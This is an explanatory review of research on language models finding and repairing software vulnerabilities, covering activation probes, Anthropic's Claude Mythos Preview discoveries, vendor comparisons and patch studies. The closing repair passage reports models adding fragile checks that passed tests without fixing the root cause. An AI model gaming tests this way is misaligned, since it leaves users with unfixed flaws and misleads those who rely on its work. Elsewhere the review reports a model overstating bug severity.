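Researchers can also estimate how strongly each token influences a model's answer. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined four small models fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. It compared the most influential tokens with the statements where a flaw could occur, such as array accesses and calls to `strcpy`. The median overlap was only 10% to 20%, though it tended to be higher on datasets where the models did better. The influential tokens had almost no overlap with the full sequences of statements that led to each bug.

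*The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, 2026) tested a newer general model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each prompt contained the function to be judged and several similar functions with their correct labels. Hannan estimated each token's influence by moving in small steps from a blank input to the real one and measuring how sensitive the answer was to each token at each step.

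The table covers vulnerable functions that the model correctly flagged. "Patch tokens" are those that the fix changed or, in NodeMedic, those where untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. The shares of the prompt are approximate because they are based on average token counts for all the vulnerable functions.

| Dataset | Patch tokens, share of prompt | Patch tokens, share of 50 most influential | Examples, share of prompt | Examples, share of 50 most influential |
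|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyVul Python | 1.02% | 0.88% | 77% | 48% |
| SVEN Python | 1.04% | 0.46% | 75% | 48% |
| PyVul JavaScript/TypeScript | 1.42% | 0.55% | 82% | 53% |
| NodeMedic | 2.32% | 1.23% | 71% | 44% |

Hannan emphasises that patch tokens made up less than 2% of the most influential tokens, while about half came from the examples. But 50 tokens picked at random would also include very few patch tokens, and an even larger share from the examples. So the results show no focus on the patch tokens, but they also don't show that the examples distracted the model.

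Patch tokens taken from a fix also fail to mark some vulnerabilities, because a fix that only adds lines, like the one for `read_name`, leaves no patch tokens in the vulnerable version. Hannan acknowledges that the method for measuring influence may not suit long prompts, so its results are weak evidence about what the model relied on.

### A direction for vulnerability

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of eight open models for information about code vulnerability. The models had 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek families. The three datasets contained 1,618, 423 and 4,101 pairs of C code, each with a vulnerable and a secure version.

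They averaged the activations of the vulnerable versions (v̄) and of the secure versions (s̄), then calculated the direction from one average to the other:

d̂ = (v̄ − s̄) ÷ ‖v̄ − s̄‖

Dividing by the length of the difference, ‖v̄ − s̄‖, gives d̂ a length of one. A function's score is how far its activations extend along d̂. The direction orders a pair correctly if the vulnerable version has the higher score, or

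(v − s) · d̂ > 0

Here is an invented example with two activations per function instead of thousands.

| Pair | Secure version | Vulnerable version | Secure score | Vulnerable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| B | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| C | (1, 3) | (2, 4) | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| D | (4, 2) | (5, 3) | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| E | (3, 4) | (2, 3) | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| F | (6, 3) | (7, 4) | 6.0 | 7.4 |
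| G | (5, 5) | (6, 7) | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| H | (8, 4) | (9, 5) | 8.0 | 9.4 |

The averages are (4.375, 3.75) for the vulnerable versions and (3.625, 2.75) for the secure ones. Their difference is (0.75, 1), and dividing it by its length, 1.25, gives d̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The score is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second.

The vulnerable version scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, but even the best threshold, such as 3.5, labels only 10 of the 16 functions correctly. It gives both versions the same label in six of the eight pairs, because the scores differ much more between pairs than within them.

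AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. The two functions usually come from different pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the vulnerable function scores higher in 40 of the 64 possible combinations, so the AUROC is 0.625.

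### Ranking a pair and judging one function

Melo and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models.

| Task | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Order the two versions of a pair | 87–88% correct | 50% |
| Tell vulnerable from secure functions, one at a time | AUROC of at most 0.648 | 0.5 |
| Tell vulnerable functions of two CWE types apart | Average AUROC of about 0.91 | 0.5 |

In the main analysis, the figure is 87–88% for layers 3 to 23 and falls to 70% at the last layer. Averages for three groups of models were slightly below 87%, at 83.2% to 85.9%.

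Melo and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is easier to read from the activations by comparing two versions of a function than by examining one version alone. Each model processed the two versions separately, and the researchers compared them by subtracting one score from the other, so the result does not show that the models store comparisons. The subtraction cancels out what the versions share, such as their purpose and coding style.

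A weak signal and a lot of shared variation are enough to produce both results. Suppose the scores follow bell curves. Let Δ be the average difference between the two versions, σ the spread of scores within each group and ρ the correlation between the two scores in a pair. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

AUROC = Φ(Δ ÷ (σ√2))

share of pairs ordered correctly = Φ(Δ ÷ (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

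A higher ρ makes pairs easier to order without changing the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.648 with 87.5% of pairs in the right order would fit a ρ of about 0.89. This estimate is rough because the 0.648 comes from a separately trained probe.

This distinction matters when interpreting the patched-pair tests in earlier sections. A model may give both versions the same verdict even though its activations reflect the fix, because both scores can lie on the same side of its threshold. The distinction also determines how people could use such a score. Someone reviewing a proposed change can compare both versions, but someone searching existing code for an unknown flaw has only one.

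The 0.91 for CWE types is less impressive than it looks because Melo and colleagues trained these probes only on vulnerable functions. A probe could separate the types by telling database code from code that copies memory, without any information about the flaw. The probes were much worse at separating similar memory-related types, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72 in one model.

### The controls for length and for a linear probe

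In the dataset of 1,618 pairs, vulnerable code was 20% longer on average than secure code, so the direction might partly encode length. Melo and colleagues estimated how the activations varied with length and subtracted that variation. The best AUROC for single functions stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 for every model, so length doesn't explain that result.

They also report that the direction survived this correction, but do not say how many pairs it still ordered correctly. If the vulnerable version is longer in most pairs, length alone would order most pairs correctly. The pair-ordering result therefore needs its own published control.

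A linear probe can also miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly, such as a property that holds only when exactly one of two activations is high. Melo and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network with 64 hidden units to classify the functions. Its AUROC was 0.635 to 0.644, no better than the linear probe's.

This makes it less likely that the simplicity of the probe caused the low score, but larger networks might still do better. The probes also received an average over all the tokens in a function, which could mask the effect of one unsafe line.

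The limit may also depend on the data. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained linear probes on Python functions with four types of flaw. On 152 functions from other projects with the same four types of flaw, the probes' AUROC for single functions was 0.77 to 0.85.

### Do these models "understand vulnerability"?

Melo and colleagues show that the activations differ systematically between the two versions. This is a much weaker claim than their conclusion that "the code models we study understand vulnerability".

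The difference may not be specific to vulnerabilities. In the pairs taken from real fixes, the vulnerable version is always the code before an edit and the secure version is the code after it. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may partly encode this before-and-after difference. For instance, a rule that the version with fewer `if` statements is riskier would order the two versions of `read_name` correctly without any information about buffers.

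A direction calculated from one family of flaws ordered 83.9% of pairs from other families correctly, on average. This could mean that the models represent something common to many vulnerabilities, but a general sign of unedited code would transfer in the same way. The direction was almost identical from layer 3 to layer 23. A signal that appears so early may well reflect simple properties of the text, since the model has had few layers in which to trace how data moves through the function.

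A direction calculated from pairs of correct and incorrect programs can fail badly in other comparisons. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) found that a direction based on correct and incorrect programs could identify correct code better than the models' own confidence. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) then tested a direction calculated from correct programs and copies with one small fault inserted. On the harder of two benchmarks, this direction distinguished originals from faulty copies 83.3% of the time. But it picked the correct program from four separate attempts at a task only 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

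The direction apparently captured how an original program differs from its altered copy, not what makes a program correct. This doesn't happen in every case, as the failure was much smaller on the easier benchmark, where the direction picked the correct program 47.6% of the time.

Wiryadi also found weaker results on unfamiliar data. The probes ordered 61% to 67% of pairs correctly on 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from their training data. In preliminary runs, they scored at chance on types of flaw found mainly in C and C++, for reasons that remain unclear. Wiryadi kept each project's code entirely in either the training or the test set. Melo and colleagues kept only the two versions of a pair together, so code from the same project could appear in both sets, which may have improved their direction's results.

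Melo and colleagues suggest separating vulnerability from edit order by comparing security fixes with other edits, such as refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. They say suitable C data is scarce. Another useful test would use edits that introduced a vulnerability. The later version in each pair would be the unsafe one, so a direction that encodes edit order would get the two versions the wrong way round.

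### Evidence that a model uses the information

Even if the direction encodes vulnerability, the models may not use it when they give a verdict. Wiryadi's results offer some support for this. When asked for a written verdict, the five models gave both versions the same answer in 72% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. Their internal probability of answering "yes" differed between versions, but it ordered only 34% to 58% of pairs correctly. The information the probes read from the activations therefore had little effect on the answers. But when the models reasoned step by step first, the probe was significantly better than this probability for only one of the five.

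A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, used probes to decide when to adjust a model's activations while it was writing code. If the adjustment changes the code, the model must be using the affected activations, at least when it writes code. Melo and colleagues leave testing their own direction in this way to future work.

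In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) disabled parts of Gemma-2-2b and retested it on C and C++ functions it had classified correctly. The table shows how many it still got right.

| Change to the model | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Replace layer 11's activations with their averages | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| Switch off 20 neurons (individual units) in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |

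The verdicts depended on these parts of the model. But damage to a model may make it answer "vulnerable" less often, whatever the code contains. Switching off 20 randomly chosen neurons would have been a useful comparison, similar to the random control Elazar and colleagues used in 2021.

The percentages are consistent with 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, out of an initial 236 of each. If these were all the functions that Gemma had classified correctly, it missed nearly two thirds of the vulnerable ones. The experiment therefore tested how Gemma reached its correct classifications, not how well it detected vulnerabilities overall.

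Al Atiiq and colleagues also found that the parts of the model that differed most between the two groups focused more sharply on safe code. They conclude that Gemma labels code vulnerable when it detects no signs of safety, such as bounds checks. This would be a sensible way to judge `read_name`, where the flaw is a missing check. But the two groups may also have differed in length or purpose, and the researchers didn't test whether adding or removing a check changed the model's response.

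None of these studies measured the activations of a frontier model. Melo and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain how models can discover unknown flaws yet do badly at classification. But the discoveries they cite came from Anthropic's far more capable Claude Mythos Preview, and outside researchers can't read that model's activations.

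## Finding unknown flaws in real software

In 2026, AI agents found thousands of real flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. On benchmarks, though, models often named the wrong line or kept warning about code that developers had already fixed. Both results are possible because agents searching for unknown flaws can make thousands of attempts and discard the wrong ones with an automatic check, whereas a benchmark usually counts every wrong answer. The number of discoveries is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a model is on any one piece of code. However, some individual discoveries suggest that the best models can work out how a complicated flaw arises.

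### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers through the Project Glasswing programme. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They estimated that there were thousands more of high or critical severity, but they could describe only a few of the flaws because over 99% had not yet been fixed.

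Their procedure was simple:

1. The model rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting flaws.
2. Separate agents each take one file, starting with the highest rated. An agent reads the code, forms suspicions and runs the program to test them.
3. The agent either reports that it found nothing or submits a report with steps that reproduce the flaw.
4. Another copy of the model judges whether the report is real and important.
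5. Professional reviewers check the most severe reports by hand before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers.

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer reports when a running program accesses memory it shouldn't. If an agent reports an overflow but its input triggers no AddressSanitizer error, the researchers can discard the finding. The researchers had previously sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by an older model, Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

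Testing models on unknown flaws also avoids a problem with most benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised a vulnerability's CVE entry or fix if neither existed when the model was trained.

### Where the localisation takes place

To confirm a memory error, an input has to make the program reach the faulty operation, and AddressSanitizer then reports where the bad access happened. This gives the trigger point even if the model never named it, but the model, a reviewer or the maintainer still has to find the root cause. Anthropic's public record (2026) has a field for each finding's location in the code, but an entry there doesn't show who worked it out.

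Every flaw that was confirmed and repaired had to be correctly located at some point, though not necessarily by the model. Fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that crash it, have found real memory errors for years without any understanding of the code.

Two of the published examples suggest that Mythos did more than cause crashes by luck. In OpenBSD, the code that handles network acknowledgements checked the end of a range but not its start, which was normally harmless. The same code could later write through a NULL pointer, but only if one number was both low enough to pass one comparison and high enough to pass another. A number could pass both because the missing check allowed values so far out of range that the comparisons gave wrong results. Someone who spotted only one of these two flaws would have thought it harmless.

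The other example is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and reserves one number to mean "no slice", but the slice counter can reach that number. The program then treats a non-existent neighbouring block as real and writes outside its memory. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and missed this, probably because ordinary videos have far fewer slices. A model is more likely to find such a flaw by reasoning about the number's two meanings than by trying inputs.

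These are showcase examples, so we can't infer from them how often Mythos reasons this well. In earlier work with Opus 4.6, Anthropic described finding some flaws by looking at past fixes or familiar risky patterns, and others by reasoning about a program's logic. A familiar pattern is a good starting point if the agent then tests its suspicion.

### What repeated runs and an automatic check add

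About a thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, uncovered the OpenBSD flaw and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

If one run finds a particular flaw with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A benchmark with a single run would record an average success rate of 0.5% for a model that finds a flaw in one run out of 200. If runs were independent, the same model would have a 99% chance of finding the flaw at least once in a thousand runs. In practice, repeated runs help less than this because a model tends to overlook the same things each time.

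Repetition also multiplies false alarms. If each of the thousand runs produced one wrong report, a person would have to find the real flaw among a thousand wrong ones. AddressSanitizer makes the wrong reports easy to discard. The models in SBVUL had no such check, so all their mistaken warnings about patched code counted against them.

The choice of model still makes a large difference when the check and the number of runs stay the same. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595.

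### What the confirmation figures cover

By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's programme had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before triage. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). That rate includes duplicates and findings that maintainers chose not to fix.

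The firms had therefore reviewed only about one candidate in six. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic sends its most severe findings for human review, so the reviewed candidates aren't a random sample, and the 94.2% may not hold for the rest. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly objects that outsiders can't judge how much skilled checking Mythos Preview's unfiltered output needs without knowing its false-alarm rate. That rate would also be the one to compare with the benchmarks.

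A model can locate a flaw correctly and still misjudge what an attacker could do with it. The evidence on severity ratings is mixed. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with Claude Mythos's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 ratings didn't match, and that the model had overstated the severity in 13 of those 14.

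Maintainers may also disagree that a finding is a vulnerability. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also stresses that Anthropic's record marked only 217 findings as fixed. The number of fixes depends on how quickly maintainers can work, so it is poor evidence that the other findings were wrong.

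Several companies that used Mythos on their own software were impressed. CyberScoop reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Microsoft used Mythos to find 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April alone, according to a ProPublica story republished by Techdirt. Epoch AI notes that Mozilla rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers, though Mythos found no entirely new classes of flaw. These companies were partners in Anthropic's programme, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in such results because its product *Claude Security* finds and repairs vulnerabilities.

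### Small models on the same flaws

In April 2026, AISLE tested whether much cheaper models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it had a reason to show that Mythos wasn't essential. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The flaw is an unchecked copy much like the one in `read_name`.

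All eight reported the overflow. Much of the answer was already in the prompt, which stated that the data came from the network and that the sender supplied the length. But seven also calculated that the buffer had 96 bytes free, the limit the fix later enforced, so they weren't just reacting to a familiar copying function.

After a reader pointed out that one model still reported a vulnerability in the patched function, Fort ran both versions three times. Six models have complete results.

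| Model | Vulnerable version flagged | Patched version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Partial results for a seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, bring the totals to 20 of 20 and 13 of 19. Half of the six models flagged both versions every time, so their perfect detection scores mean little. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, which is much better evidence, though from one function and six runs.

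The most common wrong explanation was that a negative length could pass the new check. The length can't be negative, but its type is defined in a file the models weren't given, so the test is partly responsible for the error. But C converts the length to an unsigned number for that comparison anyway, so a model that applied the language's rules could have ruled out the objection from the function alone. The models identified the fix but wrongly argued that it was insufficient, much as DeepSeek's models often did in CORRECT. They may also have chosen "vulnerable" first, because the prompt encouraged them to look for flaws, and then generated a reason.

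On the OpenBSD flaw, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole chain of events. Kimi K2 explained part of it, while Qwen3 32B called the code robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around.

A third test used a few lines of Java that look like a classic database vulnerability but are safe, because the program discards the user's input before building the query. GPT-OSS-120b wrongly flagged the code, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b correctly traced what the program did. Many larger commercial models also failed, although Opus 4.6 passed. Because the code only looks flawed, this test comes closer than the others to showing when a model is reacting to surface features.

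Fort concludes that the surrounding system matters more than the model. He argues that small models can do much of the analysis once a system has selected the right code, and that the value comes from choosing targets, checking findings and earning maintainers' trust. Cheap models can also be run on every file, while an expensive one has to be limited to selected files.

### Isolated functions and whole files

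Critics replied that giving a model the right function removes the hardest part of the search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this by giving five models either the whole file or just the function, eight times each, for both the OpenBSD and the FreeBSD flaw. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that language models work better when a conventional filter runs first.

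When given whole files, models named the right function in their main finding in only three of 80 runs. In another 18, they mentioned the right function but gave a different flaw as their main finding. When given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw in all 24 of their runs. When given only the OpenBSD function, four of the five models described at least part of the flaw every time, but Gemini always missed it. As in the agent benchmarks, models located flaws much more easily when they had less code to search.

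In at least one run on the OpenBSD function, DeepSeek R1 described the flaw correctly but then concluded that the code was safe. Google's chat-bison made the same kind of mistake in the SecLLMHolmes tests.

Semgrep describes its whole-file test as following Anthropic's method, but the test left out much of what made that method work. Under Anthropic's method, Mythos could run the program to check suspected bugs, and Anthropic made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD. Semgrep also didn't test Mythos, so its results can't show how Mythos would have done under the same conditions.

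In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the criticism about isolated code with a program called nano-analyzer. For each file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, then uses it to look for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the project for evidence, but it can't run code.

Fort tested six models on the complete FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines. They found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the patched file in one of 18. That is far fewer false alarms than in the test on the isolated function, but only three models took part in both tests, and eight of the 12 earlier false alarms came from models that Fort left out of the second. These are the results for the three models he kept.

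| Model | Function alone: vulnerable / patched flagged | Whole file with nano-analyzer: vulnerable / patched flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Total out of 9 | 9 / 4 | 6 / 1 |

False alarms fell from four to one, but detections also fell, from nine to six. The scoring was more lenient too, because on the patched file Fort counted only reports of this flaw. GPT-OSS-20b improved most clearly. It stopped reporting the flaw in the patched file but still usually found it in the original.

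AISLE's whole-file results also look much better than Semgrep's, even though most of the models were smaller. Semgrep required the main finding to identify the right function, while AISLE accepted any finding that survived its review. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight Semgrep runs, some of which might have counted under AISLE's rule. AISLE had also written its prompts for memory errors in C.

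Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. He used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and reported several to FreeBSD, whose maintainers confirmed some. This shows that a weak model can contribute to finding unknown flaws, but not how many of the hundreds of findings were real. The coding assistants may also have run on stronger models.

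The choice of model mattered even in AISLE's own tests. GPT-5.4 found a known OpenSSL flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each found it in only one. None of the models found certain other OpenSSL flaws. The system can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, but Fort goes too far in presenting the system as what matters instead of the model. Vidoc Security, another security vendor, also reproduced some of Anthropic's published findings with public models, and still considered validation the hard part.

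### Logic bugs, which cause no crash

A logic bug breaks a rule the program should follow, called an invariant, but doesn't necessarily cause a crash or a memory error, so a tool like AddressSanitizer can miss it. For example, a compression program might produce a file that doesn't decompress to the original. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using a model to find such bugs.

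The test used 21 known bugs from four projects: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The model received the code from before the fix. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input that gave different results in the old and fixed versions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). Each method had three runs per bug and up to 1,000 inputs per run. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5.

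| Method | What it involves | Bugs found, code only | Bugs found, invariant also given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | The model reads the code and looks for violations | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | The model tries to prove that the code obeys its rules, and a failed proof points to a bug | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | An engine treats inputs as unknowns and works out which ones would break a rule | 0 | 13 |
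| Fuzzing | A program tries many inputs, using checks that the model wrote | 0 | 1 |

The 13 flaws listed for symbolic execution overstate the engine's contribution. The model found all 13 while reading the source code, and the engine confirmed only two. In the three most successful methods, the model therefore found nearly all the flaws by reading code and reasoning about it.

The difference between the last two columns helps test the missing-knowledge explanation. Mythos 5 could nearly always produce an input that broke the relevant rule when it was told which rule that was. Without that information, it found at most about half of the bugs. Its main difficulty was probably deciding which rule mattered, rather than working out how the code violated it. But knowing the rule also indicates roughly where to look, so some of the improvement may come from an easier search.

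Newer models did much better at code review without the invariants. Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Opus 5.5 found 13 and that the newer models remembered some of the old bugs, so memory may explain part of the rise. The study didn't require a model to name a faulty line. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule, which is plausible for most bugs but would also give credit for a lucky input.

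These scores don't measure false alarms, because a run with one successful input and 999 useless ones still counts as a success. The check also depends on having the fixed version, which nobody has for an unknown bug. An earlier study, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how many reports might be wrong. Its agent inferred rules from Python code and its documentation, then tested them automatically. Of the agent's bug reports, 56% were valid, as were 86% of the 21 ranked highest. The agent used older models, so the rate could be quite different now.

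The runs on the old versions also turned up 316 other bugs. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 (60%) of them, so at least that many were real, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127. In current software, the proof method found over 100 errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before running them, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), Carlini had developers who know Rust better check one of the compiler findings before reporting it. For bugs like these, expert reviewers do much of the confirming that AddressSanitizer does for memory errors.

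### Different models, different findings

The security firm Echo compared the findings of three models and found that only one of the 121 issues appeared in all three sets. This overlap alone doesn't show how many of the issues were real. If most were, each model missed many flaws, and running several models would find far more than running any one. If many were false alarms, the low overlap would mostly show that models invent different problems.

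In Semgrep's tests on the whole OpenBSD file, Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the right function in all eight runs and Opus 4.6 in none. On the FreeBSD file, Qwen mentioned the right function once and Opus seven times. Both flaws were real, so false alarms can't explain the difference. A general understanding of vulnerabilities is also an unlikely explanation, since it should have helped each model with both files.

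### Repairing the flaw

A model that understands a flaw should also be able to repair it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in Chrome, the Linux kernel and four other open-source programs. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers work for 1Password, a password-manager company that used the study to launch its new security research team and a tool for testing AI-written patches.

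The researchers described the flaws to the models, so the models didn't have to find them. Depending on the condition, a model had one attempt at a patch, could check and revise it, or could explore freely. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the root cause.

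Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, had a more favourable result in its review, where 86% of patches blocked the supplied exploit. Both results can be right, because blocking one exploit is a much easier standard to meet. If the supplied exploit for `read_name` is a packet with a stated length of 200, for example, any of these patches would block it.

| Patch | Removes the overflow | Still accepts every name that fits |
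|---|---|---|
| Reject a length of exactly 200 | No | Yes |
| Reject any length above 16 | Yes | No |
| Reject any length above 32 | Yes | Yes |

Only the last would count as a success under 1Password's definition. The first suggests that the model reacted to the example without dealing with the cause, although a model that understood the cause might also stop as soon as the test passed.

1Password's low rates probably don't apply to ordinary vulnerabilities. Mierczuk and colleagues chose flaws whose official fixes were complicated and affected several files, functions or code paths. They also varied how complete and correct the instructions were, so misleading prompts may have caused some failures. A model that repairs one vulnerable path and misses another may understand the flaw but not have searched the rest of the program for it.
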